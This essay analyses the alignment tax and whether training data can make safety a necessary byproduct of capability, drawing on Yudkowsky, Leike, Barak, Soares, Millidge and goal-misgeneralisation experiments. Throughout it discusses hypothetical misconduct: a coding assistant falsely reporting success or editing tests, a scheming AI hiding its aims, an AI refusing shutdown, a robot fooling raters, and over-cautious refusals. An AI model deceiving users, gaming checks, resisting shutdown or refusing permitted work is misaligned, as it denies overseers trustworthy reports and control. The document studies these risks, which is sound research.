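# Tying AI safety to capability: whether safety can be made a necessary byproduct of capability gains, and what that would do to the alignment tax

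## What the alignment tax is, and what it would mean to tie safety to capability

The alignment tax is what developers give up to build an AI system that is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers and users intend, instead of one that is merely capable. Some writers call it the safety tax. It can take the form of extra money, computation or working time, or of lost performance. It matters because a developer who skips alignment avoids the tax and may then sell a better product, or sell it sooner. One proposed remedy is to tie safety to capability by choosing training data so that a model cannot gain the abilities its developers want without also gaining features that make it safe. If that worked, developers would save little by leaving safety out.

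The idea of an alignment tax goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), he compared two imaginary projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25% chance of success, while the other cuts every corner. He claimed that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He supported this mostly by analogy. NASA has written nearly bug-free software at 100 times the usual cost per line, and rockets would be far cheaper to design if explosions were acceptable. These analogies make some extra development time plausible but don't establish how much, and the essay predates the large language models on which researchers now measure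 the tax.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax in a talk that the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Alignment tax* dates to April 2020. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them or helping them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Tying safety to capability is about the most ambitious attempt to reduce the tax.

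The entry *Alignment tax* on the forum LessWrong describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With a total tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none at all. The entry places the real tax somewhere in between. It defines "no tax" only by performance, so a developer who loses no performance may still have a lot of work to do to align the system.

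### Three kinds of cost

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post in circulation by January 2023. One is the performance tax, a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. For example, an image generator might refuse an illustrator's request for a battle scene. Leike's own example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safeguards interfered with some legitimate uses.

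He also proposed a way to put the loss into units of computation. If the aligned model needs T% more computation per task to climb back to the baseline's score, the tax is T%. Suppose it matches the baseline only by writing two answers and keeping the better one: that doubles the work, so the tax is 100%. (Leike's other example, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, comes out in his post at 40%. But the remaining nine tenths still cost one answer each, so the total is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times the baseline, and the tax is 30%.)

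A development tax is the cost of the alignment work itself, such as wages for the people who rate a model's answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. Most of that amount does not depend on model size, so in principle the percentage falls as models grow, but he expected developers to spend more on aligning bigger models anyway.

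The time-to-deployment tax is the delay in releasing a model while it goes through alignment training, even if customers are already willing to pay for the raw version. That training took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, his team could do a decent job in three months because it could reuse data and code. These figures are old, and Leike doubted that the trend would simply continue, because existing methods won't be enough once models do work that people struggle to check, and someone will have to develop new ones.

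The three costs can change independently, which matters for any scheme that works through training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that adds examples of well-behaved AI to a model's early training, counts both how complex a safety technique is to implement and how much general ability the model loses to it. A data set that tied safety to capability perfectly might eliminate the performance tax but leave a large development tax, since someone has to write and check the data.

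### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The model gains most of its knowledge at this stage. Many developers add a shorter stage, mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text, but on a deliberate selection such as code or mathematics. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They next collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, and adjust the assistant towards answers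 that earn a high reward (reinforcement learning). For programming tasks, the reward can come from software that runs the code and checks the result. The parameters ordinarily stay fixed once the model is in use.

Developers have done most of their safety training in the last of these stages, on a model that already has most of its abilities. The usual formula for the performance tax reflects that order. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

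$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the parameters after pretraining, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for the parameters after safety training, and $\Phi$ for the score on a set of general tests. A model that scores 70 before and 67 after has paid three points. The difference can also come out below zero, in which case safety training has made the model more capable and the tax is negative.

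Not every definition allows for that. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". Only experiments can show whether the loss is inevitable, so the definition should not assume it.

The formula requires a "before" model, which a developer who builds safety into pretraining doesn't have. The fair comparison is then with a second model of the same size, trained on ordinary data for the same length of time, and producing that model costs much more than producing a test score.

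### Capability and propensity

A model's capabilities are what it can do when it tries, and its propensities are what it tends to do, given what it can do. Suppose a language model working as a coding assistant tries to fix a bug, runs the program's tests and reports the results to the user. After its fix, 3 of the 40 tests still fail. Writing code that passes tests is a capability, while reporting the three failures instead of claiming that everything works is honesty, a safety property. Reporting the failures takes both the capability to read the test results and the propensity to pass on what it read. An assistant that misreads the results gives a false report without being dishonest.

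This makes honesty hard to measure. *Thinking about propensity evaluations* points out that common tests of helpfulness and harmlessness depend heavily on what the model is able to do, and that tests called honesty tests actually measure truthfulness, or whether the model's statements are correct. A stronger coding assistant reads test results better, so its reports contain fewer errors and its "honesty" score goes up, even if its behavior hasn't changed in cases where a false report would benefit it.

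Some researchers reject the division between safety and capability. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that safety and alignment are themselves capabilities. He wants AI systems to comply with written specifications as reliably as required, measured in "nines" as engineers do (99.999% is five nines). In the discussion under the piece, he said that being able to design a chemical weapon with at least 50% probability is a capability, and so is following, with at least 99.999% probability, an instruction never to design one.

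This view has some merit. Reliability of 99.999% ("five nines") allows one failure in 100,000, so an assistant that met a million relevant requests a day would still break the rule about ten times daily. Even that level requires skill at recognising forbidden requests in disguise, applying the rule to situations its writers never imagined, and withstanding adversaries who control part of what the assistant reads. Barak compares this to commercial aviation, which took decades to reach its rate of about one fatal accident in 16 million flights.

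*Making alignment a law of the universe*, an essay on shaping training data, reaches the same view by defining a capability as a successful mapping from inputs to outputs. It treats what the model "wants" as only one of the things that make the mapping succeed. Under this definition, a model that can design rockets but usually refuses has less of a rocket-designing capability.

A commenter on Barak's post objected that following the rule takes a propensity as well as a capability. Intelligent people are all capable of reliably not committing armed robbery, but some of them commit it anyway. Hardly anyone would describe what those robbers lacked as the capability to follow instructions.

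This is partly a disagreement over vocabulary, but it affects what a tie between safety and capability has to achieve. If good behaviour is a capability, it seems natural to expect it to grow with the others (Barak grants this "some truth", but still denies that safety will take care of itself). If it is a propensity, a model can become better at following a rule without becoming more likely to follow it, and a better understanding of its situation may only help it tell when somebody is checking. The objection is the more useful position here because the robbers show that being able to comply doesn't guarantee compliance. A tie would have to make the ability to comply lead to actual compliance.

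### Four ways safety and capability can be related

Let $C$ be a model's coding ability and $H$ the honesty of its reports, as examples of capability and safety. Among the models a developer could produce with the available data, methods and budget, the two can conflict, be independent, improve together, or be necessarily linked.

When safety and capability conflict, more of one means less of the other. An assistant trained hard to admit failure might stop and report at the first failed test, while a less scrupulous one would keep trying and finish more jobs. The survey on trustworthiness traces this pattern to older work on image classifiers, which became less accurate on ordinary pictures when they were trained to withstand deliberately altered ones.

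Safety and capability are independent if a developer can change either and leave the other as it was. *How hard a problem is alignment* notes that people had fairly effective steam engines for quite a while, even though the engines frequently exploded and killed people. Safety and capability would be independent in a coding assistant if a short round of training taught it to report honestly without affecting how well it programs. The performance tax would be zero, but a second short round could remove the honesty without making the assistant program any worse, so a low tax is not evidence that safety is tied to capability. Yudkowsky's case for the longer development time starts from the orthogonality thesis, a principle close to independence, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. It follows that intelligence does not by itself produce alignment.

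Safety and capability improve together when the same training raises both. For example, a coding assistant that pays close attention to error messages is better at finding the bug and at describing what still fails. The weaker claim is that safety and capability can improve together, meaning that some method raises both $C$ and $H$. The stronger claim is that they tend to, meaning that most of the methods developers actually use raise both. Barak expects commercial pressure to push the two to improve together, because he thinks alignment will be crucial to how useful AI systems are. One reply to him was that a scheming AI, which cooperates while hiding other aims, would look just as useful until it was too late. The coding assistant raises the same worry on a smaller scale, since users who cannot check a report will reward a convincing one.

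Necessity is stricter. It holds when, for some level of ability $c$ and some level of honesty $h$, every model the developer can produce that has $C \geq c$ also has $H \geq h$. The developer then cannot produce a model that programs well but writes false reports. Suppose a coding job runs over many sessions, and each session's only memory is the report left by the previous one. If a report hides three failed tests, the next session builds on broken code and the job fails, so only an assistant that leaves true reports could finish long jobs.

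Even under this arrangement, the assistant could leave an accurate note for its next session and give the user a polished but false report. The long job requires accurate record-keeping, which is close to honesty towards the user but not the same thing. To prevent this, the developer would have to ensure that the report to the user is the only record.

Whether safety is a necessary byproduct of capability also depends on which models developers can build. A larger budget, a different training method or a later round of fine-tuning can make new models possible, and one of them may have the ability without the honesty. A single such model would refute the claim that the ability requires honesty, so seeing safety and capability rise together, however often, does not prove that they must.

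*Making alignment a law of the universe* aims for about this level of necessity, where misaligned behaviour would be as stupid a choice for an AI as denying that gravity exists. Safety and capability sometimes improve together. The question here is whether developers can deliberately make safety a necessary result of capability gains.

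## The argument that training data can make safe behaviour useful to the model

People want money mainly because it buys other things, so its value is instrumental. In *Making alignment a law of the universe*, the author applies this idea to what an AI learns. Multiplication helps with so many different goals that almost any advanced AI with a general ability to learn will pick it up, and developers would have to intervene to stop it. Alignment has no such general use by default, and the author wants to change the training data until it does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

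1. A model acquires the knowledge and skills that help it reach its training objective.
2. The training data decide which knowledge and skills help.
3. Alignment will only ever be approximate, and approximate alignment does not correct itself, because becoming more aligned is of no use to a sufficiently advanced model.
4. Developers can change the data until aligned behaviour helps the model and scheming does not.
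5. A model trained on such data will therefore acquire aligned behaviour much as it acquires arithmetic, and will correct small faults in it.

### Gravity in a world made of text

The main example is gravity. Infants know nothing about it (the author's ten-month-old daughter would crawl headfirst off the bed) and learn about it by falling. A language model never falls, but in pretraining it has to predict a vast number of passages in which cups drop and rockets burn fuel to climb. A model that has learned how gravity works predicts those passages better, so training strengthens the knowledge. In this sense, patterns in the text play the role for the model that physical laws play for the infant.

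A model trained on different text would learn different physical laws. If much of the internet described a technology that reverses gravity locally, the model would have to work out whether that technology was in use before predicting a passage. It might propose reversing gravity instead of using an ordinary engine when a user asked for a rocket design. If no such technology exists, developers can reward correct physics in post-training, and the model will mostly stop suggesting it. The author expects this to suppress the idea without erasing it, so the model may return to it when a request makes strongly conflicting demands.

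On this view, scheming works the same way. People lie and plot constantly, and even strict moral tales need a villain, so pretraining text is full of deception. Post-training then rewards good conduct in a much narrower set of situations. As evidence that the old patterns survive, the author cites the continued existence of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks do show that suppressed behaviour remains available, but not that pretraining text is the only source of scheming, since reinforcement learning can also reward a model for deceiving whoever scores it.

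### Why misalignment would not correct itself

As long as people can hinder an AI, it has a reason to cooperate with them, whatever its goals are. The author expects that reason to disappear once AI far exceeds human ability, while any flaws in the AI's values would remain.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at the company Goodfire AI, contains a more detailed case for the same claim. Suppose a quirk in the training data has taught a model that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. Eventually a wrong logarithm will stop some code from working, and the model can trace the error and drop the rule. Now suppose that data meant to teach niceness also reward flattery, and the model ends up with a desire to seem nice while making people psychologically dependent on it. This desire doesn't break any code, so if the model notices it, the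 model can only judge it by its other desires, and might keep the flattery and drop the niceness. The post acknowledges an exception for a model that wants above all to have the values its trainers intended, but developers would first have to instil that desire.

Mistakes about capability also do much less harm in training than mistakes about alignment. A developer who meant to teach a model weather records and gave it the Spanish Wikipedia by accident would still get a more knowledgeable model. A mistake in the rewards for good conduct can favour the wrong kind of model. The Goodfire post gives the example of an AI with something like human empathy, which spends part of its effort wondering whether crunching calculus problems is the best thing it could be doing. It would score worse than an AI that cared only about the next problem. Making aligned behaviour useful in training is therefore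 hard, because it has to score at least as well as every alternative that training might find, including ones that nobody thought of.

### The grid and the proposal to rewrite the data

The author of the "law of the universe" essay pictures the task as a two-by-two grid. One axis is whether developers want a capability, and the other is whether it is useful in the AI's environment. The essay's examples fit into it like this:

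| | Useful in the AI's environment | Not useful there |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers want it** | Multiplying numbers | Being nice to humans, by default |
| **Developers don't want it** | Scheming, by default | Denying that gravity exists |

The aim is to make niceness, rather than scheming, useful to the model. Societies try something similar when they make robbing a bank ruin a person's prospects. The author thinks AI will need tighter constraints than people do, but notes that developers, at least for now, have far more control over an AI's environment than societies have over a person's.

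Some abilities are both useful and dangerous. An assistant that understands deception can warn a user about a fraudulent email, but it can also write one. Deleting every lie from the training data would remove both abilities. The same difficulty arises in the author's example of negative gravity, where a model that still knows about the idea can explain why it is a myth. So the data would have to preserve the model's knowledge of deception while making deception a poor choice for the model itself.

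Nobody can work out in advance the ideal response to every possible input, so Clarke (2024), in *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, proposes starting from existing text and moving it gradually towards that ideal. An existing language model rates each piece of pretraining text against written principles and revises any that falls below a threshold. The proposed experiment would then train two small models, one on the original text and one on the revised text, and compare them on tests of alignment and general ability. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, have since tried a version of this, recasting unsafe web text as safer narratives.

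Clarke estimated that OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini could revise the 500 billion tokens of GPT-3's training data for about $187,500, although the essay gives prices twice as high as those in the estimate. At these two rates, revising a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would cost between $3.75 million and $7.5 million. This is a development tax, but a small one compared with the cost of training a large model.

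A more serious limitation is that the method needs a stronger model to rewrite data for a weaker one, so it can't produce the strongest model. The author suggests testing whether a model could revise its own training data, with the next model learning from the result and revising it again. Each round might improve alignment a little, or general ability might collapse. The author doesn't discuss the danger that a model with a slightly wrong idea of honesty would write that idea into its successor's data, and nothing in the loop would remove it. In the long term, the author hopes for a "basis transformation", a new set of concepts and patterns that would make aligned behaviour the natural thing to learn. The term comes from the mathematics of changing coordinates, but it is only a metaphor for now because nobody has shown how to find such a set.

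### Where the comparison with gravity breaks down

Ordinary text describes gravity accurately, so what a model learns about gravity remains accurate when people use the model. But deception sometimes works in the real world, so a corpus in which every liar ended up worse off would be inaccurate, just as a corpus full of examples of gravity pushing objects apart would be.

Suppose the coding assistant has learned from text in which false reports are always discovered and lead to failure. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on real tasks, where users who can't check its reports give higher ratings to the ones that claim success. This training will correct the assistant's belief that false reports never help, just as experiments with real rockets would correct a belief in negative gravity. A more capable model would probably notice the discrepancy sooner. The self-correction that was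 supposed to preserve alignment would then remove it. To prevent this, developers would have to make false reports actually fail by checking reports during later training and in use, which requires control over much more than the training text.

The argument also conflates two objectives. The pretraining objective is to predict text, and knowing how honest characters behave helps with that. Premise 3 concerns an advanced AI pursuing goals of its own, and that knowledge needn't make honesty useful for those goals. Knowledge and behaviour are more closely linked in a plain language model, because it acts by producing the text it predicts. If its data have taught it that AI assistants report their failures, it will tend to report failures when it writes as an assistant. So rewriting the data could plausibly change how a model behaves by default, but it is much less clear that the change would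 survive later training towards a different objective.

A commenter on the essay accepted that alignment would be solved if it were a law of the agent's universe, but wondered whether permanently aligning an autonomous agent's environment is any easier than permanently aligning the agent. The author replied that it isn't. An agent learns from its surroundings, so for perfect and lasting alignment the two tasks are the same. The author sees work on language models as a first step because developers build agents on top of them. It is still unclear whether some initial "map of the territory" is good enough to start an agent towards acceptable long-term outcomes, but the commenter agreed that a good map might at least prevent catastrophic behaviour in the short term.

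This reply abandons much of the essay's argument, in which the environment keeps correcting the AI, as gravity corrects anyone who forgets about it. In the comments, training data supply a good starting point, and what happens afterwards depends on an environment that developers may not control.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

Even a good method of alignment has to compete with cheaper methods. Someone commenting on *Will capabilities generalise more*, a post about whether alignment keeps up with capability, compared this to releasing mosquitoes genetically modified not to bite people. If the new genes give the insects no advantage, the modified mosquitoes die out. The commenter's solution was to tie the modification to the ability to eat a food that other mosquitoes can't, so that the insects couldn't have one without the other. Any mutant that could eat the food but still bit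 people would have to be stopped at once. The commenter wanted alignment to work the same way, raising capability and becoming more durable as capability grows.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues at greater length for looking for such methods. Its authors had surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. They accept that companies will keep building more capable AI, and conclude that an alignment technique that also raises capability would be better than one with zero alignment tax. In the best case they can imagine, the technique would certainly remove the risk of human extinction and raise capability so much that anyone trying to build AGI would have to use it to keep up.

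The paper's first example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of post-training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. RLHF makes models less toxic and much better to work with. All the leading companies use it to some degree, probably more because they couldn't compete without it than because they fear catastrophe. According to the paper, GPT-4 is both far more useful and far more aligned than its raw pretrained version.

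They also quote Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which reported that alignment training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. The result was important at the time because it showed that the performance tax could become a gain as models grew. But the paper predates ChatGPT, and the training rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the better scores could come entirely from the helpfulness training.

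The comparison between GPT-4 and its raw version has the same weakness. A raw model may be able to answer a question but instead continue the text with ten more questions, as if it were a page of homework. Training it to answer makes its existing ability easier to use. Measuring the alignment tax requires a comparison with a model that has had equally good training in helpfulness but none in safety.

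Another of their examples is process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. They describe OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, as the strongest evidence so far that process supervision improves both capability and alignment, and cite a fourfold improvement on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it had used process supervision to train o1. Without that confirmation, the improvement is evidence that a model can get better at reasoning and at resisting jailbreaks together, but it can't be credited to process supervision.

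The authors are most excited about what they call prosocial algorithms, mechanisms such as empathy and theory of mind (working out what others think and feel) that they suspect already run in human brains. They expect that an AI that automatically considered how its decisions affect others would be both better to cooperate with and unlikely to want to kill everyone. One commenter objected that an agent that must also serve someone else's goal will be worse at achieving its own. The authors replied that the agent's own goal should include the welfare of others, so there would be no second goal to compete with it. That answers the objection as stated, but it assumes that developers can put concern for others into the goal. Theory of mind alone won't produce that concern, since a con artist also needs to read people well. The authors offer no experiment in which learning to understand others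 also produced concern for them.

### Can the same methods serve either end?

The most important objection in the comments is that a technique invented for alignment may raise capability only because someone can also use it for capability. This applies to the commenter's own proposal, an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Developers could have it consider whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Checking the ethics as well takes slightly longer, so the alignment tax is small but still positive. The commenter made the same point about RLHF. If raters were told to reward only helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, capability would probably not suffer and might even improve. Another commenter said that RLHF can train either a moderator that removes spam or a bot that writes more convincing spam.

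The reply separated techniques that developers can point at either alignment or capability from techniques that inherently improve both. It put RLHF in the second group because RLHF accounts for so much of the difference between GPT-4 and the raw model. This doesn't really answer the commenter's objection, which was about what would happen if the raters rewarded something else, because it only addresses how useful RLHF is as companies currently practise it.

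In an experiment at OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and rewarded the model for showing those traits (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026). Compared with a baseline that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone, the model did better on 44 of 53 separately constructed tests, which covered deception, cheating on tasks and health advice, among other things. It also did better on capability tests. Its score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test.

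That is a negative performance tax relative to the baseline. The one drawback was that the model refused 2.7% of requests in everyday chats, up from 1.5%. The researchers then trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative tests of alignment and health advice, this model did not improve significantly over the baseline, while the one rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven.

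The objection therefore holds for this method at least. Changing only the reward, while keeping the same conversations and training procedure, was enough to lose the safety gains. A developer could choose either reward, so nothing in the method forces them to take the safety gain. We would know whether choosing the helpfulness reward also loses capability only by comparing the models trained with each reward on science and programming. The published capability figures instead compare the beneficial model with the baseline.

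### Does learning about human values bring having them?

Companies already make synthetic data to raise capability, so one commenter on the negative-tax post expected even selfish companies to accept large synthetic data sets that demonstrate human values. This would work well if models easily learn values from data, and the commenter thought they do, citing the researcher Beren Millidge. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued the opposite in 2022.

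Soares holds that capabilities generalise further than alignment, so when an AI becomes able to master subjects far from its training, its competence will carry over but its good behaviour will not. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn". He argues that very different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so training tends to produce general competence from many starting points. This doesn't determine what the AI will use its competence for, and nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones that developers prefer.

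He illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains an AI to let operators remove it from games, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI suddenly becomes much more capable. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so the AI no longer accepts shutdown as it was trained to, but what it learned about thinking clearly still works.

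His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured hunger and sexual desire because they led our ancestors to have descendants. When humans became intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness, they kept these desires instead of adopting fitness as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

This is a single case, and it differs importantly from AI training. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not make them want it directly. A language model has already learned what honesty means before post-training begins, and developers can reward it for acting on that concept. Soares admits that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust their methods. His claim that competence leaves goals open is more convincing, but it doesn't follow that training leaves them open too. Training always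 produces some tendencies, and it takes experiments to find out whether they are the intended ones. Soares says good results on moral questions from today's models would hardly change his mind, since he expects such results before the turn. He would reconsider if people came to understand intelligence better, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without the turn happening. His position is consistent, but it means most tests available now can't count strongly against it.

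Millidge gives five reasons for the reverse view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), all based on the claim that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about.

He starts from the reward models used in RLHF, which are often a small component on top of a large language model. This shows that judging takes little extra computation once the large model exists. But the small component relies on what the large model has learned, so this is weak evidence that judgement will hold up where the large model's understanding fails.

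He adds that a cautious system can treat anything it is unsure about as bad, whereas a system that has to get things done can't avoid uncertainty so easily. This caution helps only when the system can detect its own uncertainty, so it doesn't protect against outcomes that wrongly look good.

His theoretical reason is that checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. But a proof contains everything needed to check it, unlike a plan with effects ten years away. In one early experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which convinced some of them that it had grasped the ball.

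He also appeals to ordinary human life, in which people criticise results far more easily than they achieve them and, he thinks, seldom mistake bad situations for good ones. Fraud may be a counterexample to the second claim. His last reason is that young children know what they want long before they can get it. This is true, but if anything it supports Soares, because children know their own wants and can understand what their parents want, such as for them to go to bed, without wanting it themselves.

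Millidge concludes that values come "mostly for free" when a model learns from text, since people write about values all the time. This is convincing as a claim about knowledge. But he admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by trial and error, and he warns that a powerful model trained directly against a weaker reward model may find bad answers that score well. Soares could accept nearly all of this. He grants that models can learn to answer moral questions as well as any others. He compares this to chimpanzees, which follow human cues better than squirrels do but wouldn't be any keener to give up enjoying food if they were cleverer.

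The remaining disagreement is about whether training can turn the knowledge into a motive. In the comments on *Will capabilities generalise more*, one side argues that training on human preferences corrects bad behaviour in the same way that reality corrects false beliefs. The other replies that such training corrects whatever scores badly, and deceiving the raters can score well. A third participant thinks both sides put too much weight on the score. On this view, penalising an AI whenever it lies changes the habits of thought that led to the lie, so the AI may become honest without ever having the score as its goal, though the participant admits that it may also learn "some totally alien other thing".

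In a separate run of the OpenAI experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health for the 5%, and the model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for behaving properly rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Good conduct can therefore spread well beyond the subject in which developers trained it, which gives Millidge's position some support. The experiment doesn't test Soares's prediction, because the two models started from the same point and received the same amount of training, and neither had made the kind of leap he describes.

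The result for the model trained for general helpfulness fits less well with the idea that values emerge without targeted training. It started with the same knowledge of human values as the other models and trained on the same morally difficult conversations, but it did not improve significantly on the alignment tests. Scores improved when the researchers rewarded a model for acting on that knowledge.

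## When training makes a safety feature necessary rather than merely present

When OpenAI's researchers rewarded a model for good conduct, it also scored higher than the baseline on science and programming. The result doesn't show whether a third model, free to behave badly, would have scored even higher. One general objection is that it usually would, because for almost any goal and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent can achieve more of it unsafely.

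To see why, let $\Pi$ be the set of all the ways an agent could behave, $S$ the safe ones among them, and $V(\pi)$ how far behaviour $\pi$ achieves the goal. Then

$$\max_{\pi \in S} V(\pi) \leq \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi),$$

since the best option in the whole set is at least as good as the best option in any part of it. A constraint can leave the best attainable result where it was or lower it, but can't raise it. The inequality alone doesn't prove that the unsafe agent does better, because one of the best options may happen to be safe. That becomes less likely as the rules forbid more.

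The objection applies most strongly to safety properties that forbid actions. Suppose the coding assistant must not edit the tests its code has to pass. Sooner or later it will meet a bug it can't fix in time, and an assistant without the rule would edit the test and pass. A rule against using passwords it comes across would also make it fail some tasks it could otherwise pass. An assistant too weak to exploit a stray password loses nothing by leaving it alone, so a rule can seem to have no effect on a small model's performance but significantly reduce a larger one's.

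Other safety properties are skills, such as understanding what a user meant or knowing which of one's own conclusions are uncertain, and skills don't remove options. An assistant that can tell a guess from a firm conclusion checks the right line of code before building on it, and an unsafe agent without that skill would do worse at the same job. But the best unsafe agent would have the skill too. It could know exactly how doubtful its fix is and still tell the user that the fix works. So capability training might make self-knowledge necessary, but the objection still applies to sharing that knowledge with the user.

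One reply is that the objection compares the best possible agents, which training doesn't produce. Training adjusts parameters in small steps from a particular starting point and stops when the time or money runs out. An unsafe agent that would score slightly higher doesn't matter if training never reaches it. This is a fair reply, because necessity concerns the models that a developer can produce. But for the same reason, training may stop at a model that lacks a safety feature even though the feature would have raised its score. This happens often in small experiments.

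### What necessity requires

For capability training to make a safety feature necessary, four things have to be true:

1. The feature adds information about the right output that no cheaper feature supplies.
2. The model uses this information to produce its output, and doesn't just represent it somewhere inside.
3. The model uses it in all contexts, including ones that look nothing like the data that created the tie.
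4. The tie still holds in deployment, when people are using the model.

Information theory has a measure of what a feature adds. Let $Y$ be the right output, $Z$ the cheaper cues that the model already uses, and $F$ the safety feature. The conditional mutual information of $Y$ and $F$ given $Z$ is

$$I(Y;F \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid Z, F),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the output, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Pretraining reduces a loss that also counts bits, so $I(Y;F \mid Z)$ is the most that the feature can save a model that already makes full use of the cues.

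The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Imagine training text made of coding logs, each of which ends in a correct one-word verdict, "works" or "fails". The two verdicts are equally common, so the answer is a fair bit. A cheap cue, the programmer's tone in the last message, is right 90% of the time for either verdict. It leaves

$$H(Y \mid Z) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

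The safety feature here is tracking what the code actually does, regardless of what the programmer hopes. This determines the verdict, so learning it saves 0.469 bits. If each log also prints the number of failed tests just above the verdict, a model can predict the verdict from that line and saves nothing more by following the code. If the line is absent but such logs make up only 1% of the training data, the average saving over all the data is 0.01 × 0.469, or about 0.0047 bits, and the feature has to compete with everything else the model could learn.

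A single convenient line can therefore destroy the tie, and a developer can't foresee every such line. Which cues are easy to extract also varies from model to model. A model computes every feature from its input, so no feature adds information to the whole input. The safety feature adds information only relative to the cues that the model can extract more easily, and a larger model can extract more of these. It might predict the verdict from punctuation habits that a smaller model misses, and a tie that held for the smaller model could then disappear.

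### When two goals earn the same reward

The video game CoinRun is a good test of what happens when the safety feature, here the intended goal, gives an agent no advantage in training. The agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the far right, so going right earned the same reward as pursuing the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents dodged obstacles as competently as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

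The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: in a new situation an agent keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correctly given for the coin throughout, but the coin always lay in the same place in the training levels, so an agent could also earn the reward by learning to go to that place.

Even two parts of the same agent learned different substitutes for the coin. One part chooses the actions, and the other, the critic, estimates how much reward each situation will bring. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An agent following the critic would have stopped at the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases.

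Scores alone can hide this failure. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent heading right often bumps into the coin. The first agent's lead could come entirely from surviving the monsters and lava better. A test of coupling needs the same kind of baseline, because a model that lacks the safety feature may produce safe-looking behaviour fairly often by accident.

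More varied training data helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a related maze experiment, where the agent had to find cheese in the upper right corner, it kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

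In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening them. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Occasionally it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

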